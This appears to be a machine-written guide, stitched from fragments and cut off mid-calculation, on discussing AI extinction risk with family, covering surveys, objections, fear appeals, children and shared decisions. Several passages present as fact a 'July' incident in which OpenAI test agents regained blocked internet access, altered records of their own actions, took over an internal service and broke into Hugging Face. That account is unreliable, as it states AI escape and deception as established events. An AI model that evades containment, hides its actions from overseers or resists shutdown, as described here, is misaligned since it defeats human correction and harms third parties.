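The idea that an AI would resist correction is usually the one newcomers find strangest. Researchers call the reasoning for it instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals tend to need some of the same things to achieve them, such as staying switched on. An AI with the goal of winning a contract can't win it once it's shut down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

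The July agents regained internet access after OpenAI had closed off their earlier route, and some tried to alter records of what they had done. But others ended their own runs, giving up on their tasks, to show the group how the scorer worked. That fits the theory, which treats survival as a means to a goal, and is hard to reconcile with films in which machines cling to life. The weak point is the assumption that an AI with a reason to resist will do so and succeed. Training might teach an AI to accept correction, or its behaviour might be too inconsistent to resist for long.

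The last step, about competition, rests mostly on what insiders such as Jacob Coxon say about the race. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that something had taken over its internal software service. That looks hasty, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, since few customers want a supplier whose AI breaks into other firms. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and held back its largest planned training run, at what it called significant cost.

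Her husband can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates. Five steps at 80% come to about 33%, and five at 50% come to about 3%. He shouldn't take the product too seriously, because it covers only one route to disaster and leaves out whether an AI that resisted would win. People also rarely give any step more than 90%, so splitting the same argument into ten steps would make it look much less likely. The exercise is more useful for finding the step he and his wife disagree about most.

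### New species, aliens, children and dogs

Explanations written for newcomers often compare AI to a new species, to aliens on their way to Earth, or to a child or a dog in training. Each comparison makes part of the argument easier to understand but also implies something false.

Calling AI a new species suggests that humans could disappear without anyone planning it, as the Neanderthals did. But unlike a species, AI wasn't shaped by natural selection to survive and reproduce, and it depends on people for computers and electricity, whereas animals find their own food. The comparison also suggests a single group with shared interests, but the July agents interfered with one another's work and argued over tactics. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing those agents as three successive "AI civilisations", and said that OpenAI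 had encouraged this human-like picture.

The alien comparison conveys that something powerful and unfamiliar may be only a few years away. But it is a poor way to persuade a neighbour to support a rule, because it suggests that nobody can stop AI from arriving, when in fact people decide whether to build the next system. Unlike aliens, who would arrive complete and with a history unknown to us, AI learns largely from human writing and comes in successive versions, which testers can study before release.

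Of these comparisons, training a dog best explains why good behaviour doesn't prove good aims. An owner who scolds his dog for stealing food may teach it to leave food alone, or only to wait until he has left the room. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, and a child shares most of her parents' emotional make-up before they teach her anything. The comparison with a child can therefore be too comforting, since parents expect children to outgrow their control and this usually turns out well. It is also too gloomy in one respect, because parents can't read a child's thoughts, while engineers can at least read what a model writes as it works, though that may not be everything that drives it.

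An office example avoids imaginary creatures. If a help desk pays its staff for each complaint they close, someone will start closing complaints without solving them. A listener who has worked in an office will believe this at once, though it only explains how an unintended aim can arise.

### What experts estimate

The most quoted expert figure comes from a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One version of the question asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Kestin and Soares, the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very large numbers.

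The 5% figure summarizes widely varying answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, partly because respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Others objected that some of the funding came from effective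 altruist organisations.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 15% of the people invited took part. Those who had given the subject little or no thought had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers volunteering in large numbers, but it is also a reason not to rely on the number.

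A newer survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict it. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Karanam, a member of the survey team, wrote a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers, "our survey suggests not".

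The 3% figure can't support such a broad answer. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, just as people who fear AI may leave it off a list of three threats to humanity. AI Impacts, which organised the older survey and so isn't a neutral judge, adds that only 4% of the people contacted for the newer one responded.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts it surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unworried because they haven't encountered the argument, but they may equally have skipped the literature because they found its conclusion implausible.

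*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Such lists aren't reliable even about one person's view. This one puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts it at 50%.

Experts were no closer to agreement in 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and the AI researcher Andrew Ng disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom called the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning shot so far, while Khlaaf thought headlines about rogue machines had missed the real story.

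She could tell her father, "In the best-known survey, most AI researchers thought things would probably go well, but the typical one still gave about a one in twenty chance of something as bad as extinction. A few famous ones say it's much more likely than that, and others say it's practically impossible."

### "It's science fiction"

Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers, and writers choose that ending because it is exciting. Someone who has seen it many times may believe it on very little evidence. Readers commenting on Hugging Face's report of the break-in compared it to the plot of a *Terminator* film. Van Erven's complaint is a more serious version of this objection, because a prediction of extinction that doesn't explain how it would happen is hard to tell from a story.

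But a film about an event doesn't make the event more or less likely. She can read her husband the five sentences and ask which one is fiction. AI agents breaking out of tests were fiction until recently, and now they appear in incident reports. He is right about the last part of the story, because every account of how AI would get from breaking into servers to killing everyone is a guess. She should tell him so instead of making up a story about robot armies.

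### "Just switch it off"

AI runs on machines that people own, keep in buildings and supply with power. OpenAI stopped the July test runs and blocked access to the main model, even for its own researchers. If these measures worked on agents skilled enough to break into a well-defended company, it isn't obvious why they should fail later.

It worked slowly, though, because someone first has to notice the problem and decide to act, and that took OpenAI weeks. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, and rebuilding it wiped the message board, but agents had created another by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. A more capable system might hide its behaviour until it had copies elsewhere. By then hospitals and banks might also depend on it, so switching it off would do serious harm.

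The objector is right that an off switch is worth having and that it would probably stop today's systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican proposed in Congress the day after OpenAI's disclosure, would require large AI companies to build one, but the switch would help only if the companies noticed in time that they needed to use it.

### "The companies are selling hype"

Klonick (2026), a law professor, makes this case well in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She argues that OpenAI described its own containment failure as proof of how capable its models are, shortly before a planned public share sale. The victim even joined OpenAI's programme for using the same models in defence. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that helps to advertise an industry's grandest claims by accepting them. Executives who sign warnings about extinction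 while racing to build the technology fit the description.

Some people went further and suggested that OpenAI had staged the break-in. Häggström criticised a Swedish robotics professor for raising that possibility, and Klonick rejects it too. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, published its account and gone to law enforcement five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The warnings also did not begin as advertising. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. The paper also cites Yoshua Bengio, an academic and the most cited living scientist, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

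Her husband should still discount what a company says about the power of its own products. He can give more weight to victims, outside investigators and people who have left the company. Klonick also makes a strong point that if the public thinks only about unstoppable machines, lawmakers may forget ordinary negligence rules, such as making a company pay when its tests harm somebody else.

### "Every generation predicts the end of the world"

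Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Intelligent people have believed such warnings, given up their savings or decided against having children, and then had to live with those choices when the predictions failed. Someone who has seen several such predictions fail has good reason to be suspicious of the next one.

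That record should lower anyone's starting estimate, but it can't lower it to zero. If 100 earlier warnings had all failed, a standard rule for estimating from an unbroken record would still give the next one about a 1% chance of being right. The record is also slightly biased in the sceptic's favour, because nobody would be left to write down a correct prediction of extinction.

The more important question is whether this warning resembles the failed ones. Miller relied on his reading of the Bible, which no experiment could check. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard feared that a nuclear chain reaction could power a terrible bomb. He had a mechanism that other physicists could test, and he was right. The argument about AI falls somewhere in between. Experiments can test whether training produces unintended aims, but they can't yet test whether a superintelligence would take over. The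 objector can reasonably ask her which result would make her less worried.

### "The harms we already have matter more"

AI already helps people commit fraud, make fake pornography of real women and reject job applicants unfairly. The victims can be interviewed, and lawmakers know roughly how to address many of these harms. Money and political attention are limited, and Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. Someone who lost her job because of a faulty algorithm may well feel that experts would rather discuss extinction than her case.

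The usual reply is that a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than any harm AI does now. But that figure depends on the 5%, which nobody can verify. At a thousandth of that chance, it would be 400,000. She shouldn't expect this calculation to settle the argument, and it can sound callous to someone who has already been hurt.

She can say instead that worrying about one kind of harm doesn't seem to make people care less about the other, as Hoes and Gilardi found, and that many of the same rules would help with both. The objector has a good argument when the two causes compete for the same research grant or the same hour in parliament. People who put the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand should probably use that hour to address fraud.

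## Talking with family and friends, including when they are frightened

Someone who has prepared answers to all these objections will be tempted to use them all on her husband, who may have only one objection or may just be tired that night. This could do a lot of harm if it makes him dread the subject. They will be talking to each other for years, so she loses little by leaving most of the argument for another day.

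### The conversation in order

She should pick a time when neither of them has to be anywhere soon and he can leave if he wants to. He can't leave during a car ride, and at a holiday meal other people would be listening. She can ask him, as long as he is free to say no: "I'd like to talk about the AI news for twenty minutes. Is tonight all right?"

A relative's casual question can start a frightening conversation that neither person planned. Suppose a student tells his mother over lunch that he wants to do a doctorate so that he can help people. She asks how, he mentions existential risk, and two questions later he is telling her that AI could kill everyone. He would do better to answer her first question with "I want to work on making AI safe. Part of the reason is frightening, and I'll go into it if you like." Then she can decide whether she wants to hear it at that moment.

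The next step is to ask a question. Bernard and McNall, in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, suggest asking a child, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" The question works just as well with adults. The answer shows what the person already knows and what to talk about.

People often want to know something different from what the speaker has prepared to explain. In Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, the reporter's mother texts after Jacob Coxon's resignation to ask, "Why would that researcher say that?" She is asking about his motives, so explaining how a superintelligence might escape control wouldn't answer her question. A better reply is that he thinks the companies are moving too fast, that he left before his shares vested, and that some former colleagues agree with him while many researchers elsewhere don't. This takes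 twenty seconds to say, so she can then ask something else.

The speaker should also say what she is unsure of before the listener notices it himself. She should be specific, because "I could be wrong" applies to any claim and doesn't help him judge this one. If she says "I don't know how an AI would get from hacking servers to killing people, and I haven't seen a convincing account of it," he learns where the argument is weak.

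Asking him to repeat what he understood can sound like a teacher checking homework. She can take the blame herself by saying, "I'm not sure I explained that well. What did you take from it?" If he says, "You think we'll all be dead by 2030," she has something to correct. She has explained her view well if he can describe it accurately, even if he disagrees with it.

Then she should stop, preferably a little before he wants her to. Short answers, jokes and glances at a phone are the usual signs that he has had enough. If she says "that's enough for tonight" and starts again while they are washing up, he will have less reason to agree to talk next time.

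### Frank advice and gentle advice

Some speakers assume that an intelligent person who isn't worried about AI must be missing a fact or a step in the argument. They listen closely for the gap, fill it, and say exactly how bad they think things are, without softening it to sound respectable. The Center for AI Safety recommends a gentler approach. Speakers start from something everybody wants, such as technology that works as intended. They tell the story of how they came to worry instead of following a script, and they leave the listener some hope.

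Despite their different tones, both approaches call for listening first and admitting uncertainty. They also share a weakness, which is that the other person may notice that the speaker is listening for an opening. The frank speaker listens for a gap, and the Center suggests using the listener's own concerns as entry points, for example by moving from worry about unemployment to the risk of humans losing control.

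It is sometimes right to assume that a sceptic is missing a step in the argument. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* is a first-person account by a sceptic who hid under a school desk in nuclear drills and later heard that nuclear winter, and then climate change, would kill everyone. The sceptic asked a chatbot how AI could plausibly cause extinction and found some of its ideas "scarily plausible". The explanation made a difference, but the sceptic had gone looking for it. A relative who opened with "you're missing something" might have heard about the scares of the 1980s instead.

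Some people who doubt the risk know the field well. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about an AI or a virus escaping a lab and killing millions, he would worry about the virus. A speaker who assumes that every doubter lacks information has no way to discover gaps in her own knowledge.

"Don't hedge" is good advice if it means avoiding vague language, but bad advice if it leads her to leave out doubts she really has. Any reasons she gives for hope also have to be true. The Center's examples include safety testing by the US AI Safety Institute, which has had a different name and different priorities since 2025.

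Experiments on political canvassing offer a partial test of both approaches. In three field experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, arguments alone had no effect on prejudice. The same conversations reduced it when the canvasser and the voter also exchanged stories without judging each other, and the reduction lasted at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the story group would show less prejudice than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, against 50% by chance.

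Later work examined which part of the conversation mattered. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested several ways of using stories separately, and their evidence favoured "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone from the group in question. *Listen for a change?* tested the role of listening in video conversations of about ten minutes between trained canvassers and 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened well and without judgement. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but it did not make the story more effective.

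That is discouraging for anyone who listens in order to persuade, but it is fairly good news for a married couple, because a wife benefits when her husband thinks better of her, whether or not he changes his mind about AI. If she doesn't know what is bothering him, she also still has to listen to find out, whereas the canvassers arrived with their story ready.

The results on stories don't transfer easily to AI. An immigrant's story is evidence about immigrants' lives, but a woman's story of how she came to fear AI is mostly evidence about her. Telling it can help her husband understand why she is distant. If her father asks whether the danger is real, he needs to hear her reasons too.

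### A letter to friends and family

George Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI* is a full-length example of the personal approach. Rosenfeld helps run the work on global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. Around Passover in 2026, he realised he could no longer sit with people he loved and say nothing about what he expected. He sent the letter at the start of April, and his employer published it about six weeks later.

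He begins with his job. He says that the scenarios his team considers sound like science fiction, that his views are not mainstream, and that he was sceptical himself for a long time. He also says it feels "strange, and lonely" to hold such views without sharing them. He then explains why AI could matter so much, how soon it might happen, the risks, the benefits, and what a reader could do. His relatives know why he is writing to them before they reach a claim they might reject.

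Most of his evidence concerns speed and money. He cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling regularly. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $9 billion two years later. The five biggest technology companies were on track to spend over $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice the cost of the whole Apollo programme after inflation. He also describes how the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted in January that AI would manage 24-hour programming tasks by the end of the year, then raised her forecast to over 100 hours within a few months.

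These figures suit a relative who thinks of AI as a toy. But they go out of date fast (by publication, Anthropic's reported revenue had reached $45 billion), and they don't cover the dangers. Rosenfeld gives those far less space, listing catastrophic misuse, extreme concentration of power and AI takeover. He spends one paragraph on takeover, where he admits that it is less intuitive than the others and links to a deeper explanation, which he says it needs. His relatives are most likely to question this claim, but they have to follow the link to find the reasons for it.

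His handling of doubt is the best part of the letter. He thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst outcomes. He says the investment could be a bubble and the trends could level off, and he admits that he doesn't yet find AI very useful in his own work, even though this weakens his case. However, some important qualifications are only in the notes, including the warning that scores on tests like METR's are hard to translate into real-world effects. He also tells readers how alarmed to be before they have weighed the evidence, writing that "the clock is ticking" and that society is "asleep at the wheel".

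He asks readers who are persuaded, or just intrigued, only to learn more, form their own views and think about what they would do if they became convinced. He mentions contacting a politician or changing jobs only as possibilities. He also gives them a reason to oppose him, that people may die of diseases a faster AI programme could have cured.

He got mixed responses from people who already followed the subject. One strongly related and said he had recently ruined Greek Easter. Another, who doubted that AI would transform the world so soon, offered to bet up to $10,000. Neither response shows how a mother with no background in AI would take such a letter.

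The reader can put a letter down, reread it or leave it for a week, which she can't do with a conversation. But the writer can't see which paragraph frightened her. Anyone borrowing Rosenfeld's approach could use half as many statistics, explain AI takeover properly, and end with "Which part sounds wrong to you?"

### How these talks go wrong

When the speaker notices she is making the same point for the third time, she can ask whether the listener finds it unclear or disagrees with it. Repeating it will not help in either case.

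A less obvious failure starts with a reasonable question. Her husband asks what anyone could do about it, and she suggests an international agreement. He asks about China, the president and all the money at stake. She has no good answers, because these problems are very hard, and after the fourth question he decides there's no point worrying about something she can't fix. By then she is answering as if solving these problems were her job. She may want to snap that the danger is his problem too, but he doesn't believe the danger is real, so this only tells him that she has ignored his view. She could say, "I don't have a plan, but that doesn't make the danger any smaller. Are you asking whether it's real, or whether anything would help?"

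Sympathy can cause friction. Suppose a woman tells a friend that AI frightens her, and he says how hard it must be to live with that fear. She bristles because he has responded to her state of mind instead of what she said about AI. But her distress is the only part of the problem he is sure exists. It may help her to imagine an aunt who sincerely believes that her nephew will go to hell for loving a man. Most people could be kind to the aunt, but they couldn't discuss how to save him without sounding insincere. The friend is in much the same position. She can thank him and then tell him which conversation she wants: "I'm all right. I'd like to know what you make of the argument."

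The Center for AI Safety warns that people shut down when someone treats them as a "potential convert". A speaker may be doing this if she steers every topic back to AI or feels pleased when her listener looks worried. The resemblance to a religious mission is uncomfortable, because she too is warning of a catastrophe he can't see and hoping to persuade him. She should be able to tell him what evidence would lower her own estimate of the risk. If she can't, it is fair for him to suspect that she is trying to convert him.

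He may also politely change the subject by asking, "Did your sister ring?" He may be bored, frightened, unconvinced or wondering about her sister, and she should answer the question.

### Do people shut out reminders of death?

A worried speaker may prefer a grander explanation, that the listener can't face the thought of dying. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested something similar as one reason extinction messages do badly. The idea draws heavily on terror management theory, which holds that people have developed elaborate psychological defences against knowing that they will die.

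*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard test. Some participants write in detail about their own death, and others write about a neutral topic such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. In the classic studies, people who had thought about death defended their country more strongly.

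Treger and colleagues repeatedly failed to reproduce this. The largest attempt, Many Labs 4, also failed. In that project, 21 laboratories repeated an experiment from 1994 with about 2,200 participants and found no effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory objected that some of the laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. *Are we truly special and unique?* reports another failure, with Spanish participants, and concludes that earlier studies had probably overestimated the size of such effects. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might fear death less than Americans do. The researchers couldn't rule that out but thought it unlikely.

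Even if the effect is real, the test measures how people rate an essay about their country, not whether they stop listening during a conversation at home. People do avoid unpleasant subjects, but this research gives a wife no grounds for telling her husband that he is in denial. Telling him so would also leave him no way to disagree, since she could attribute any objection to fear.

### What frightening messages do

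There is stronger evidence on fear appeals, which are messages that try to scare people into following a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. In the terms used above for the canvassers, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time.

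The messages worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a lasting habit. They also worked better with an "efficacy statement", which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can do it. Messages without one had weaker effects but didn't backfire. In 89 of the 248 studies, the messages mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested terror management theory's predictions about such messages and found no support for them.

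Older research was less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear could produce defensive avoidance as well as action, and that it changed behaviour most when the message also gave people confidence in the remedy. In the six experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured behaviour, the threat had an effect only when confidence in the remedy was high. Both analyses support giving people a remedy, but the larger one probably deserves more weight on whether fear backfires, because six experiments is a small number.

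The kind of reassurance seems to matter. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Messages had more influence when they told people that the recommended action works, for example that vaccination is the single most effective protection against tetanus. Telling people that they could take the action made no detectable difference.

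Warning people about AI is harder than warning them about tetanus, because there is no vaccine to offer. Nothing one person does will reliably prevent a catastrophe, and a speaker who implies otherwise is making it up. It still helps to suggest a single, smaller action and describe it accurately: "Writing to our MP about incident reporting won't fix this. But campaigners have already got more than a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures, so politicians do listen."

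These studies also measure a message's effectiveness by whether people followed its recommendation, and they weren't designed to measure how people slept afterwards. A campaign might accept some lost sleep in exchange for a thousand letters to parliament, but a wife talking to her husband has little reason to.

### Someone who is already afraid

Suppose a friend texts at midnight, "Are we all going to die??" A useful reply might be, "I don't know, and nobody else does either. In the biggest survey, most AI researchers thought things would probably go well, though plenty see a real danger. Are you OK tonight?" This answers her without laying out the argument about AI risk or promising anything the speaker can't deliver, and it ends with a question about how she is.

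Often the fear comes from a misreading. If a friend thinks the experts have predicted everyone's death by 2030, correcting that will calm her more than sympathy will. Explaining why people find AI so frightening helps less. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why flying scares people more than driving. That doesn't show that AI is safe, since some new things are dangerous, and familiar ones such as cars kill many people who aren't afraid of them.

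People who know a lot about AI can still be shocked by warnings about it. Shammas's CNN article of 28 September 2026 describes Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who had founded an organisation on AI and jobs. She read the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school, and stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. She cleared her morning to write about her fear on X.

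Other parents reacted differently. In Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, the Bulgarian translation of the article, Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, describes the danger as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind. She keeps it there by concentrating on him, and says she has to believe her family has a future. A therapist from North Carolina travelled to Washington with the campaign group PauseAI US, showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, and ended every meeting in tears. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, would rather focus on the harm technology is already doing to children's education and mental health.

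Reporters look for striking cases, so we can't tell from these women how common each reaction is. But the therapist and Black both take the subject seriously, which is why a speaker shouldn't judge how seriously someone takes it by how upset she looks. If a friend copes by reading about AI for ten minutes a week and then going to the park with her son, nobody needs to tell her she should feel worse, since being frightened doesn't make anyone safer.

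### Talking to children

The couple's ten-year-old daughter comes home and asks whether robots are going to kill everybody. Bernard and McNall advise against the natural response, "Don't worry about it", because they think it teaches a child to take her worries elsewhere. They would ask what she has heard and which part bothers her, help her name the feeling, give a short answer suited to her age, and leave the subject open. Her real fear may be much smaller than her question suggests. Perhaps a boy on the bus told her that the tablets at school are listening.

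They cite no study for any of this, and McNall's company supplies programmes of this kind to schools. *We need real human connection more than digital simulation*, written by psychologists, agrees with them about silencing children. It describes a colleague's father who allowed only good news at dinner and cut off anything else with the word "Next". The oldest child later developed a severe drug problem, though one family can't show that the rule caused it. Still, asking a child what she has heard is easy, and chatbots are a newer reason to do it. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which about one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, so a girl whose parents brush off her fear of AI may well discuss it with a chatbot instead.

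Bernard and McNall's sample answer needs changing. They would tell her that very clever people share her worry and are going more slowly and carefully because of it. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, but the industry as a whole was still racing, and a bright ten-year-old will find that out. Her parents could say:

> Some of the people who make AI are worried that it could get dangerous. Lots of grown-ups are working on making it safe, and some of them want stricter rules for the companies. I don't know exactly how it'll turn out. It isn't your job to fix it, and you can ask me about it whenever you like.

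A five-year-old needs a one-sentence explanation and then her normal routine. A sixteen-year-old can hear the whole argument, including its weak steps, and may want to do something about it or may think her mother is wrong. No child needs a percentage or a year, because she is likely to take either one to mean that the disaster is certain.

Parents who disagree about AI should decide beforehand what they can both truthfully tell their child. The answer above would probably work for this couple, since he can accept that some people are worried and she can accept that nobody knows how it will turn out. They should avoid having their daughter carry each parent's opinion to the other, or letting her learn that being frightened pleases one of them.

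### When worry needs professional help

Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that more of their clients were anxious about AI. The report also cites a survey in which the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Jenny Matthews calls concern about AI reasonable, but she asks whether it has begun to consume someone's daily life.

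For milder worry, the couple suggest reading less about AI and working on things you can control. Justin Matthews distinguishes looking something up out of interest from looking it up out of fear. Fearful reading tends to happen late at night and rarely leaves the reader feeling informed. For moments of panic, Jenny Matthews recommends naming five things you can see, four you can feel, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. She suggests it for a tight chest or trouble breathing, but anyone who has these symptoms for the first time, or severely, should get medical help, since anxiety may not be the cause.

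A friend should suggest a doctor or therapist when the worry has lasted for weeks and the person is sleeping badly, missing work or school, drinking to cope, or withdrawing from people she loves. A child who refuses school or can no longer sleep alone needs the same attention. The therapist doesn't need a view on AI, because the treatment is for the panic and lost sleep, and even a well-founded fear can make someone ill. Saying "You should see someone" during an argument about superintelligence is insulting. The friend is much less likely to offend by mentioning a specific symptom and offering help, as in "You haven't slept properly for a month, and I'd like to help you find someone."

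If someone talks about suicide, or says there is no point in living because AI will kill everyone anyway, a friend or relative should stop discussing AI for the time being. They should ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves, stay with them, and get help at once. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland the Samaritans answer on 116 123 at any hour. If the person is in immediate danger, the friend or relative should call the emergency services.

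## Making a decision that cannot wait when people disagree about the forecast

A couple can talk about AI kindly and clearly for months and still disagree about when it will change their lives. If the bank needs an answer about their mortgage by the 15th, they may not have to agree on a forecast first, because the same option can be best for both of them even if their forecasts are quite different.

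Governments face a similar problem when they plan dams and flood walls. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely each outcome is or how much it is worth. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then pick the best option for it. In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) explain that this stalls because people know the forecast will determine the choice, so they push for the one that favours what they already wanted. A husband who wants the bigger house, for example, has a reason to believe forecasts that AI will arrive late. Kalra and colleagues propose testing every option against everyone's forecast first, then seeking agreement only on what to do.

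### Waiting has a cost

Waiting until we know more is sometimes a decision in itself. If a university gives away unclaimed places on 1 June, someone who is still thinking on 2 June has turned theirs down. In *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James called a choice "forced" when nobody can avoid it by declining to choose.

People also put off decisions because the decisions are important, even when they gain nothing by waiting. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, asked 200 Americans to imagine that their employer had offered them a retirement plan that seemed to suit them. They could join at once or look for more information and decide later. When the plan affected 80% of their retirement income, 87% put off the decision, compared with 69% when it affected 3%. The gap remained in a second experiment (79% against 65%), even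 though people could switch plans or leave at any time after joining. It also remained in another experiment where waiting cost money. It disappeared only when one option was clearly better than the others.

These choices were hypothetical, and listing "decide later" as an answer probably led more people in every group to choose it. Still, a wife who tells her husband that this is the most important decision of their lives may give him a reason to postpone it.

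In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) studied people who used a coin toss to help them make a difficult real-life decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Those whose toss favored a change were more likely to make it, and they were happier six months later than those whose toss favored staying put. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. But his participants were already torn, so the result doesn't give contented people a reason to make a major change, and six months is too short to judge whether pursuing a degree was a good choice.

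### Real deadlines and assumed ones

To test a deadline, the couple can ask who set it, what happens the day after it passes, and what they would have to accept in return for an extension. The university's date is real, but she might learn by phoning that she can defer her place for a year. The bank may renew its offer at a different interest rate. In either case, the couple could take longer to decide if they accepted the new terms.

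"We have to decide before AI takes all the entry-level jobs" fails this test because nobody set the date. The deadline is a forecast, so the couple should treat it as part of their disagreement.

Urgency can also spread from person to person. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, discussed this below her 2022 essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*. She suspects that people pass on claims of emergency partly because the claims feel urgent, and before thinking them through. She would treat "this is an emergency, so you must do this" about as warily as a request for money. A claim can spread this way and still be true, so she also tells people to examine the evidence directly. One reader who reviewed the essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive because every move is forced and nobody has to weigh anything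 up.

### The procedure

1. State the choice in one sentence, with the last date on which you can still make it.
2. List the options, including doing nothing, doing part of it, and doing it in a way you could undo.
3. Ask how each option would turn out if AI changes your lives soon, later or hardly at all.
4. Work out the break-even probability, which is the chance of fast change at which two options are equally good.
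5. See whether your forecasts fall on the same side of it.
6. Choose.
7. Write down a date or an event that will make you look at the choice again.

The early steps resemble the *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for Two* (Stacey, Lewis and O'Connor, 2025), a free two-page form that Canadian researchers designed for health and social decisions. Each person separately rates how much every advantage and drawback matters to them, from 0 to 5. The two are meant to get more information if they disagree about facts, and to take turns listening if they disagree about what matters most.

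That is sensible advice for a choice between two operations, but more information won't settle the date of AGI by 1 June. Ord argued in his Forethought essay that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad range of dates. A couple can use the break-even probability to find out whether they need to settle the date.

### A degree or a job

Suppose Priya has to choose by 1 June between a four-year degree and a job she could start now. She is deciding with her partner Tom because they share their money. They score each option out of 100, counting pay, debt, enjoyment and anything else they care about. By "fast change" they mean that, by the time she graduates, AI can do most of the work the degree would train her for. They give each option the same score whether change comes later or hardly at all, because either way she would have years to use the degree, so they combine those two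 cases as "slow change".

They score the degree at 100 if change is slow and 20 if it is fast, and the job at 70 and 50. If *p* is the chance of fast change, the chance of slow change is 1 − *p*, and the average scores are:

- degree: 100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p*
- job: 70 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p* = 70 − 20*p*

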